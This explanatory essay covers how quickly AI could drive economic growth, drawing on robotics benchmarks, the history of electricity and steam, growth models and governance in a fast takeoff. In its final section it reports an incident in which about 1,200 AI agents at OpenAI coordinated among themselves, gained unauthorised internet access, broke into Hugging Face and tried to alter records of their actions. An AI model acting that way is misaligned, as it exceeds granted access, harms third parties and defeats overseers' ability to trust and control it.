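### Why building takes years

Part of the delay in building a fab or a power plant is physical. Concrete has to harden, and a silicon wafer has to go through its manufacturing steps in order. Governments can't waive this work, but better methods may shorten it, and managers can overlap some of it.

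Supply chains cause delay because buyers have to wait while manufacturers fill other customers' orders. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects these queues to be worst at the start of a boom. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods would rise before they fell. The queues would shrink once suppliers had expanded, which would require new factories of their own.

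Permits and safety reviews are the easiest delays to remove, since they depend only on people's decisions. Governments removed many such delays for the Covid-19 vaccines. Doing the same for power plants and factories could leave people who live nearby less protected.

A simple model shows how much the total delay matters. Suppose working machines turn out new machines at a rate a, and each new machine takes L years to build and install. The machines that start work today come from the smaller stock that existed L years ago, so steady growth at a rate g requires

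g = a × e^(−gL)

The middle column of the table assumes that machines would double every year if there were no delay. The last column assumes they are ten times as productive.

| Time to build and install | Doubling time | Doubling time with machines 10 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 1.2 months |
| 6 months | 16 months | 3.7 months |
| 1 year | 19 months | 5.5 months |
| 2 years | 24 months | 8.5 months |
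| 4 years | 33 months | 14 months |

With ordinary machines, even a four-year delay makes the doubling time less than three times as long. Delay matters much more once machines become more productive. Tenfold productivity would make growth ten times as fast without delay, but less than three times as fast if everything took two years to build. Ord found the same pattern in AI research, where the time between generations limits growth more than the size of each gain does.

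An economy could therefore keep accelerating for a long time while fabs still took years to build, but it could not double every month until builders found much faster methods. Forethought expects those trying to speed up AI to work on faster construction as the gains from quicker feedback loops run out.

### Robots that build robots

In an industrial explosion, physical production grows faster and faster once robots and factories can build more robots and factories. Going from 10 million robots to 10 billion, which is more than one per person, takes about ten doublings. That would take ten years at one doubling a year, or two and a half years at one doubling a quarter. Most of the robots would be built near the end. With yearly doublings, there would be 320 million robots after five years, and the tenth year alone would add about 5 billion.

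Damon Binder, a researcher at the foundation Coefficient Giving, has tried to work out which doubling time is realistic. He assumes that nobody invents any new technology, but that AI can do all the intellectual work people do at a competitive cost. He says present-day AI is not close to this. The supply of workers now limits production, because investment can't create more of them. A company that builds twice as many factories can't staff them, so rich economies consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment.

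Binder's data come from input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Companion tables list the buildings and machines that each industry uses. John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow if it reinvested its output. If the number of robots could double in a month but the steel mills supplying robot makers needed a year to double their output, the robot makers would soon run out of steel. His calculation gives the mix of industries that lets all of them grow at the same rate.

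Using the American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. With construction delays included, doubling would take well under two years. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive would hardly change the result, because they are a small part of total output. If the economy reinvested only half of what it produced, it would double every 20 months.

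These rates apply to an economy that already has its robots. In Binder's model, today's economy takes several years to double its total production. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, because power plants need a lot of capital. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. The example of 10 million robots therefore begins some years after capable AI arrives.

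Binder thinks the rate would be higher, because companies designed the methods of 2017 around human workers. In an interview with Forethought, he also discussed why a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure. If capacity doubles every year, today's capacity will make up only about 3% of the total in five years, so there is little point in building a factory to last fifty years.

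In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for doubling times as short as a week. They divide the explosion into three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce themselves without people, and finally machines build things atom by atom. Living cells show that matter can copy itself within hours, but a bacterium does so using ready-made nutrients, and nobody has built a machine that works like one. Binder's figure of about a year deserves more weight because it depends on industries that exist.

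### Materials, energy and rare skills

Binder argues that the raw materials wouldn't run out, which is many people's first concern. He says the Earth holds enough minerals for an economy far larger than today's, and that mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would slow growth very little. He is probably right about the first few doublings of the economy. But no one can infer from 2017 prices what ore would cost at a hundred times today's output, and opening a mine takes time as well as money. Forethought notes that innovation has more than made up for growing scarcity in the past, but the economy then doubled only every few decades, which gave prospectors and engineers far longer to respond.

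Energy is a more definite constraint. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate. Binder estimates that an economy that relied on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants instead would take closer to two years than one to double. At that rate, the 10 million robots in the example would take nearly twenty years to grow to 10 billion.

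Binder is least convincing on the tasks that machines can't learn. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. This is a form of Amdahl's law, and 20-fold growth would give engineers more than four doublings in which to automate the remaining task. But the argument assumes that the freed workers can do that task. If it is adjusting the machines that print advanced chips, a million former drivers would not help for years, and the few thousand people with the skill would limit the whole industry. Reed's doubts about whether AI could learn TSMC's methods from recordings of its staff are therefore a bigger problem for Binder's forecast than a shortage of copper.

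Binder also dismisses slow adoption, arguing that a delay of a few years is a "rounding error" when nobody knows whether capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks an industrial explosion will never happen, but a few years matter a great deal for takeoff speed because they determine whether society has two years to adjust or ten.

Governments could also forbid the build-out. Binder expects that some government would always allow it, since an automated economy could operate almost anywhere and would soon make its owners far richer than their neighbours. The chip supply chain weakens this argument. Forethought lists Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as important parts of it, so a few governments could slow robot production everywhere as long as they agreed and nobody else could make advanced chips.

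### What robots can do in late 2026

Binder argues that robot bodies are already good enough. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, and since the late 1940s people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material. The machines lacked a mind that could see and adapt. He expects any AI that could do every remote job to be able to operate a robot too. Recent tests give this view some support, but they also show how much manual work AI still can't do.

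Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced Google DeepMind's newest robot-control model on 10 November. DeepMind had tried it at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany on Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), another model kept track of the work while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into the right containers, succeeding 96% of the time.

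The robots did real work on active production lines, but the trial was only a proof of concept. DeepMind did not disclose how long it lasted, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line ran, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. If the 96% success rate applies to each bracket, a robot would fill a ten-bracket container without a mistake only about two times in three, and would complete a job with 100 such steps perfectly less than 2% of the time. People can correct the mistakes for now, but robots that build robots without human help would have to notice and fix their own.

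Success also depends heavily on the task. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the company's figures for the previous model, from July. A robot with a many-fingered hand unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but installed one in only 36%. It succeeded 44% of the time at tying a rubbish bag and 32% at using a dustpan.

General-purpose language models can now control robots without special training. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (25 November 2026) tested this in simulation. Each model controlled a virtual Unitree G1, a small humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model practised each of ten tasks five times and could keep only its own notes and code. It then tried each task in ten new scenes that varied the room, lighting and layout.

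The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded in all 30 attempts at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, but in less than half of its attempts at the other seven tasks. Together, the models got five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none of them put any laundry into a washing machine. The pattern fits a machine that is good at working out what to do but poor at handling objects. Real motors, slippery plates and worn parts could make the results worse.

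Scores were lower in a test on real robots, but they are rising. The robotics company XDOF had models control two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model also tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

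Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds the same acceleration across several benchmarks. Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, rates each one by its odds of outperforming an older system. The leader's rating rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year. Odds exaggerate progress near the top of a scale, because raising success from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds by nine. But the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time also rose in those three months, from 25% to 43%. General language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots, as Binder's argument would predict.

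Robots remain slow, and the most capable systems cost the most to run. Playground projects that if the recent pace continues, the best system will complete 90% of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, for about $12 a task. That would pay a $30-an-hour worker for 24 minutes, so the robot would still be too expensive for putting away a plate. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks by replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock. This excludes the cost of running the AI that controls the robot, which for now may be more than the cost of the body. The cost of running AI at a given level of capability has been falling quickly, so it will probably remain an obstacle for years at most.

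### The order and pace of an explosion

Physical limits would eventually end an industrial explosion, and quite soon if it went fast enough. The Earth receives several thousand times as much energy from the Sun as people now use. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that total in about thirteen years, and the heat and the loss of land would cause serious trouble well before then. But an economy a hundred times the size of today's, which would already be unrecognisable, would still be far below this limit.

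The nearer constraints determine what happens first and how quickly. In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, better software and chip designs are not enough to keep AI progress accelerating. The explosion has to wait for new fabs, so it starts at about the pace of AI progress from 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only later. In another, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows down, and the feedback loops that depend on chips follow more gradually. In both, AI would probably become far more capable than people at intellectual work years before robots could rebuild the physical world. Construction delays make it very unlikely that the world would be transformed in weeks, but they are no reason to expect the transformation to take a century.

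For people in need, the early years might bring little relief. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If half of all production went into growth, total output would have to rise about 20-fold, or a little over four doublings. If the first doubling took four years and each later one took 20 months, the world would get there in nine or ten years. Binder likewise expects it to take about a decade after full automation, provided that whoever owns the machines wants to build houses and hospitals with them.

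## Electric power and AI in the economy: how long adoption takes and who gains

Binder's forecast of wealth for everyone about a decade after full automation assumes that firms make good use of new machines as soon as they have them. It also requires the output to reach people who own no machines. Both took much longer with earlier inventions. American factories needed about forty years to benefit much from electricity, and British workers gained very little from the first half-century of the Industrial Revolution.

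### Rebuilding factories around the motor

Power stations began selling electricity in 1882, and by the early 1890s engineers had most of the basic technology they needed, according to Inc42's *AI And Electricity*. But in 1900 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. *Computer And Dynamo*, by the economic historian Paul David (1989), used this delay to explain why measured productivity was growing slowly at the time even though computers were improving rapidly.

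A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to the machines. Owners had to put machines where the shaft could drive them, even if the work would have flowed better in another order. The first owners to electrify only replaced the steam engine with an electric one, and productivity barely improved, according to History News Network.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe how factories next moved to "group drive", in which several motors each turned a shorter shaft for a cluster of machines, and later to "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Only unit drive changed the factory itself. Without heavy shafts overhead, builders could put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Managers could line up the machines so that materials moved straight through, and could rearrange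 one department without stopping the others.

Owners were slow to do this because it seldom paid to scrap a factory that still worked. If factories last 40 years and owners replace them only when they wear out, a quarter of factories will have a better design ten years after it appears. Electricity also had to get cheaper. Large regional utilities cut their prices substantially between 1914 and 1917, helped by political changes that freed them from most regulation by town governments.

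The gains were large when they came. For about three decades, American manufacturing output had grown less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it. From 1919 to 1929 it grew more than 5% a year faster, while electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80%. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, so a few lucky inventions can't explain the acceleration.

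David and Wright think the productivity surge came from electricity combined with higher wages and good conditions for investment. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Expensive labour gave employers a reason to reorganise, and the investment conditions let them build.

So nobody can assume that AI will also take forty years. Steam took even longer. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that its gains came only after 1830, more than fifty years after James Watt began selling his engines. With both steam and electricity, firms had to reorganise before they benefited from the new machines.

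### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels described the misery of English factory workers in 1845, at a time when their employers were growing rich. The economic historian Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named the period after him and put numbers on it:

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Over the 120 years, output per worker rose 2.8-fold and wages 2.5-fold, so wages almost caught up with output, but few people who started work in 1800 lived to see it. By Allen's estimate, the average real wage did not grow between 1800 and 1830, the decades when the famous inventions came into use. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half in the middle of the nineteenth, while the share going to profits rose from 20% to more than 40%.

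Allen explains both the pause in wage growth and its end by the supply of capital. The inventions created a huge demand for mills and machinery. Capital was scarce, so the return on it roughly doubled, from near 10% to over 20%. Owners saved part of their profits and built more mills. By the mid-19th century, the supply of capital had caught up with what the new technology required, and wages began to rise in line with output. Allen doubts the older theory that surplus farm workers held wages down, because only 36% of the workforce was in agriculture in 1801.

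Other historians dispute the figures. Gregory Clark believes that wages grew faster and output more slowly than Allen's data show, though Allen finds Clark's series unconvincing. Crafts agrees with Allen that output per worker grew faster than what workers' pay could buy, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. On his account, wages kept pace with the value of what workers made, but the things they bought became relatively more expensive, so rising profits don't explain the pause in living standards.

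If Allen is right about how the pause ended, AI may not bring the wage growth that followed it. Building more mills raised wages because every mill needed workers, but adding more AI systems would not if they could run without people. Economists had also begun to see stagnant wages alongside soaring profits before generative AI existed. Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019) said this pattern broadly described the United States over the previous few decades.

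### Weak links

In 2019 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled AI as the latest stage of automation. Their model includes an effect that William Baumol noticed in the 1960s. Playing a string quartet takes as many people and as much time as it did in Beethoven's day, so as machines make other things cheaper, quartets take up a growing share of costs. In the same way, whatever machines can't do comes to dominate the economy and holds back its growth.

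Charles Jones has since developed the idea with Christopher Tonetti. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". They ask what would happen if machines became *infinitely* productive at some tasks while nothing else changed. Let s be those tasks' share of GDP, and let σ be the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is below 1 when every task is essential. Output then rises by a factor of

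(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5, this equals 1/(1 − s), the same ceiling as in Amdahl's law. Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3, which lowers the ceiling.

| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 times the output | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

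Unlimited free software would make the country about 1% richer on their preferred figure, and unlimited free thinking would make it less than a fifth richer. These results count only the direct effect and leave out any discoveries the free thinking would lead to, which are what most of the hope for AI rests on.

Jones and Tonetti therefore also built a model in which machines help to produce ideas, and ideas make machines better. In the long run, the outcome depends on the last few tasks:

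- If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes, and all income goes to the owners of capital.
- If people must always do some tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them. Nearly all income then goes to workers, because they are the only scarce input left.
- If the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, growth explodes when a number called Φ is greater than 1.

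The formula for Φ is

Φ = r × (h + m × k/(1 − k))

Here r is the return to research effort, which they set at one third for the whole economy, and k is capital's share of income, about 0.36. A 1% larger stock of ideas makes people h% more productive at their tasks and machines m% more productive at theirs. They set h at 0.5. If machines in general keep improving as fast as they have in American business since 1950, m is about 4.1 and Φ is about 0.95. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, m is about 10 and Φ is about 2.

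The first case brings no explosion. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and in 2060 people are only 13% richer than they would have been on the old trend. In the second case, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. In a simple equation with the same Φ and the same starting growth, income would become infinite in 23 years. Weak links stretch this to about 40 years, because growth takes off only once machines have taken over nearly all of them.

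The forecasts depend on a shaky measurement of how fast machines took over work in the past. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines had begun to do them, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people in American business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

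More importantly, past industries may all be poor guides to AI, because even the computer industry automated its work with machines that could not do research. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones does. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously they take weak links.

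Because of weak links, the harms of AI may also come before the benefits. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that breaking a single link can do great damage. An AI that was superhuman only at software could not make everyone rich, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system.

### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth as world output rising more than 30% above its previous peak in a year. At 30% a year, output would double in about two years and eight months. They see about an even chance of widespread automation followed by such growth this century.

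Like Binder, they argue that AI able to replace workers would let an economy build its workforce out of its own output. Let K stand for all its machines, including AI workers, and A for its technology:

Y = A × K^β

If a country copied every factory and worker, its output would double, so β would be 1. A shortage of land or energy might make β smaller. But a larger economy also does more research, which raises A. Growth keeps accelerating if r + β is greater than 1. A well-known estimate puts r for the American economy at 0.32, so β only has to exceed 0.68. That r would be far too low for a software-only explosion, but here better ideas only have to make up for the scarcity of land and energy.

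Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could pass 30% without any new technology, if AI workers were cheap enough. In their model, the cost of building an AI that does one person's work must be below

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is now the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They estimated the cost at $15,000, from the price of chips in 2023 and a guess that matching the brain takes 10¹⁵ calculations a second. A country that invested 20% of its output would just meet the condition. If the brain needs ten times as much computing, the cost is $150,000, and the country would have to invest everything it produced. They expected chips to halve in price about every two and a half years, which would make up a factor of ten in a little over eight years. The estimate covers only chips and electricity, so workers who need robot bodies would cost more.

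In their third argument, Erdil and Besiroglu accept weak links. Suppose machines take over 90% of tasks, people keep 10%, and σ is 0.5. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, output would rise tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu get a hundredfold rise because they move all the workers and equipment from the automated tasks into the remaining tenth, which raises output there tenfold. If the hundredfold rise took less than about 17 years, growth would average over 30% a year. Both calculations are correct, but the actual rise would depend on how well displaced office workers could do the remaining jobs, which might include nursing or rewiring houses. Erdil and Besiroglu rely least on this argument because nobody knows what share of tasks would be left or how long the change would take.

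They considered it unlikely that regulation would prevent explosive growth. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and merchants from exporting machinery, but smugglers got both out, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. AI might be easier to control for a while, since training a leading model takes enormous data centres. But governments that restricted AI would be giving up far more wealth and military strength than Britain was trying to protect.

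The economic models support Erdil and Besiroglu on one point that sceptics often miss: ordinary growth theory predicts an explosion if machines can replace people at nearly everything for less than it costs to employ them. The models provide much less information about when that will happen, and almost none about how long firms will take to use such machines.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think firms will take decades to adopt AI. In their 2025 essay, and in a later guide on their site AI as Normal Technology, they compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects at the pace of other general-purpose technologies. A method has to become a product, people have to learn to use the product, and organisations and laws have to adapt to it. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and better models remove few of them.

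*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but the model has diffused only when people use it for things that matter. Nearly a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a "thinking" model, fewer than 1% used one on any given day. Narayanan's World Bank slides on *AI as Normal Technology* cite figures from the early years of generative AI, when about 40% of American adults used it, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. If it saved a quarter of that time, labour productivity would rise by 0.1 to 0.9%.

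Some bottlenecks have little to do with intelligence. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from not upgrading it is well known. In law, if both sides use AI to write longer and better briefs, clients may be no better off. Narayanan also recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades.

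The obvious objection to the comparison is that AI, unlike an electric motor, could help reorganise the workplace that adopts it. AI workers could write the software that connects them to a firm's old systems, sort out its records, train its staff and draft its new procedures. They can also use the firm's existing email and forms, so a manager could take one on much like a remote employee, without rebuilding anything first. A reader commenting on AI as Normal Technology asked what would happen to its argument, which depends on organisational bottlenecks, if AI removed them.

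Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits lie outside the technology, so an AI can't overcome them by improving its own design. This argument is persuasive where somebody can block adoption, as in hospitals, courts and air traffic control, but weaker where new firms can enter freely. Much of the gain from electricity came when investors built new plants instead of altering old ones, and a new firm made up mostly of AI workers wouldn't have to wait for a forty-year-old building to wear out. In fields such as software and marketing, adoption could take years instead of decades.

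The thesis is also narrower than its title suggests. As *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out, Narayanan and Kapoor do not apply their account of future work to superintelligent AI, a concept they consider incoherent. They also concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Their argument works well for AI that still needs people to direct it, but it can't rule out the kind that Erdil and Besiroglu have in mind.

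### The American economy in late 2026

By the third quarter of 2026, AI had not yet brought explosive growth to the US economy. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' release *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) reports that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher that quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years, and at that rate output per hour takes 33 years to double.

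We can't tell from the figure how much AI contributed. Even a contribution as large as Narayanan's highest estimate, 0.9%, would be hard to detect, because productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next. Building data centres adds to output before anyone benefits from the AI inside them, while hardly any of the value of useful advice from a free chatbot appears in GDP.

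Slow growth now does not rule out fast growth soon. An economist studying American factories in 1915 would have seen decades of disappointing productivity and no sign of the boom that began in 1919. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, a future with full automation and one with permanent weak links look the same for 75 years. The 2.1% figure is consistent with both sceptical and optimistic expectations.

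Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, *International Business Times* reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026). According to the article, 2026 is on course to be the first year that this share has been below half since records began in 1929. This resembles Engels' pause, when output also grew faster than wages.

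But total pay can rise while labour's share of income falls. If national income grows 4% and labour's share slips from 50% to 49.6%, total pay rises about 3%. The measure also leaves out the self-employed, whom Allen included, so its level is not comparable with his. Gross income includes the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. AI chips lose their value within a few years, so a country that buys more of them will see labour's share of gross income fall even if shareholders are no better off.

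The cause is uncertain too. Labour's share was already falling in the 2000s, long before chatbots, and economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of a few dominant firms. To blame AI, they would need to show that the share fell most in the industries that use AI most, and that pay there lagged behind output. The aggregate figure shows only that growth was already reaching people less through wages as AI began to spread.

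### Ways to share the gains

The gains spread mainly through wages in Britain after 1840, and could do so again while weak links remain. Narayanan wants governments to invest in whatever becomes more valuable as automation spreads, such as training, open data and energy supply. This would help people move into jobs that machines can't do. It would help little if machines learned those jobs too, and a 55-year-old accountant may not be able to become an electrician.

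The best-known alternative is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, which is roughly a tenth of national output and more than the country spends on pensions and defence combined. If explosive growth raised output tenfold, the same payment would cost only about 1% of output, and a tenth of output would be enough to pay each adult some $120,000 a year.

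Critics also expect people to stop working. An American trial gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and they worked a little over an hour a week less than a comparison group. That effect is small, though a payment people expect to last for life might have a larger one. If machines did most of the work, people working less would hardly matter. A more serious worry is that people with no other income would depend on a government that could stop paying.

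Giving people a share of the capital might protect them better. The richest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, so most people would gain little from a boom in profits. In 2021 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed that large companies give a national fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year. The fund would also collect a tax on land and make payments to every adult. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from invested oil money since 1982. One objection is that a fund large enough to support everybody would give whoever ran it great power over companies.

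Both plans need taxes, and economists disagree about what to tax. A tax on robots would protect some jobs but slow the automation that creates the gains. A tax on profits falls more directly on the winners, although companies can move their profits abroad. It could also reduce investment. In Allen's model, profits paid for the investment that eventually raised wages, so taxing them heavily in 1810 might have prolonged the pause in wage growth. A public fund could avoid this by reinvesting part of what it collected, as private owners did.

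None of these plans would do much for people outside the countries that tax the AI companies. One commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's site, writing from Argentina, noted that their reassuring picture assumes capable regulators and working courts, which much of the world lacks. In 2020 researchers, most of them at Oxford, suggested a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high level, such as 1% of world output. A company has little to lose by signing while such profits seem remote, but it would have a strong incentive to get out of the promise once it earned them.

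Timing also matters for national plans. Alaskans voted to create their fund in 1976, the year before oil began to flow through the pipeline, so nobody had to give up income they were used to.

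## A century of change in a decade: control and power in a fast takeoff

Alaskans knew years in advance that their oil money was coming. In a fast takeoff, where the world itself changes quickly, people would have to make much bigger decisions with much less warning. Even if AI delivered every invention optimists hope for, the outcome would depend on whether governments, voters and the people supervising the AI could keep up.

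### The Cuban missile crisis in 31 hours

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that all the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 had happened by 1935. Astronauts would have walked on the Moon in mid-1929. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months, and 30 newly independent states would have formed within a year.

The most telling example is nuclear weapons. If a century of change had been compressed into a decade, the Manhattan Project would have begun in October 1926, and the first bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis, which lasted 13 days in 1962, would have been over in 31 hours. President Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

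The record of the crisis supports him. When the president learned of the Soviet missiles on 16 October, most of his advisers favoured bombing them. They argued for most of a week before he announced a naval blockade instead. At ten times the speed, they would have had about 14 hours. Khrushchev's first offer of a settlement took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy, more than a third of the length of the shorter crisis. The two governments agreed on a direct line the following June, eight months after the crisis. A tenfold takeoff would have produced nearly seven years' worth of new weapons in that time.

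The danger comes from what MacAskill and Moorhouse call "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up and people don't. They compare it to living through the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If people's thinking sped up along with everything else, the same events would just happen sooner. Institutions also keep fixed schedules. A president elected for four years would govern through forty years' worth of change. During the pandemic, American regulators had to give 15 days' notice of the public meeting on Pfizer's vaccine.

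AI advisers could help by forecasting the effects of a policy or finding terms that two rivals would accept. But people would still have to understand the advice and agree to act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only that the fast decade would need preparation, not that it would be worse than the slow century.

### What can wait for a superintelligence

One reply is that people only need to work out in advance how to make a superintelligence trustworthy. They could then ask it to handle everything else, and no other preparation would matter if they failed. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can be left for AI to solve. For example, if AI will soon be much better at finding drug candidates, there is little point in spending more on the search now.

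Other problems arise before there is a superintelligence to help solve them. A group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country. They would then control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could ask it to restore the old balance of power. Some remedies, such as negotiating a treaty or replacing an unsuitable leader, also take years however good the advice is.

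Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. A government with a one-in-five chance of ending up with all the world's power and resources would probably prefer a guaranteed fifth. If it values resources by their square root, so that four times as much is worth only twice as much, then on a scale where having everything is worth 1, the guaranteed fifth is worth about 0.45 and the gamble 0.2. The United States and China could therefore both gain by promising now to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Once one of them had won, it would have no reason to make that promise. It might also break a promise it had already made, so the bargain would need to be enforceable against a much stronger party.

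People can also postpone a problem until they have better help. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, because whoever reached other stars first might keep them indefinitely. People can also get help sooner. Officials who handle sensitive information often can't use the best AI models, and changing procurement rules early could give them good advice months sooner, when each month would matter most.

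### Viruses, runaway agents and unchecked power

Chan and colleagues, whose September 2026 paper has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, see three main dangers in an intelligence explosion: change could come faster than society can adapt, people could lose control of AI, and the checks on power could fail.

Change is most dangerous where AI speeds up a threat more than the defence against it. In computer security, attackers and defenders both work with software, so they may keep pace with each other. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, whereas somebody has to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. Covid-19 shows how little faster design might help. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, so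 instant design would have saved at most two days of the eleven months before anyone outside trials received the vaccine.

The loss of control could begin inside the companies. As AI takes over research, people have fewer opportunities to notice faults and may lose the expertise to fix them. A flawed system could then pass its flaws on to its successors. Speed makes this worse. Chan and colleagues calculate that at ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. A five-week safety test would then set a company back by as much progress as a year's delay does now.

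Chan and colleagues give a recent example of AI escaping supervision. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents inside OpenAI were supposed to work separately on tests of hacking skill. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. People eventually stopped the agents, but Chan and colleagues fear that more capable systems could keep running on computers their developers don't control.

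Checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone else. A four-month lead in AI is modest today, but if progress were ten times faster, it would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. A state might turn such a lead into military dominance, and rivals who expected this might attack first. Coups could also become easier. They need soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some usually refuse, but fewer people could refuse if machines did those jobs.

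Chan and colleagues also give reasons why these dangers may not occur. AI could become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it does at everything else, which would give society time to respond. AI could speed up safety research, and rivals might catch up quickly enough to preserve a balance of power. Slow experiments and construction would delay new weapons as well as new medicines, but they would not delay a cyberattack, which needs neither.

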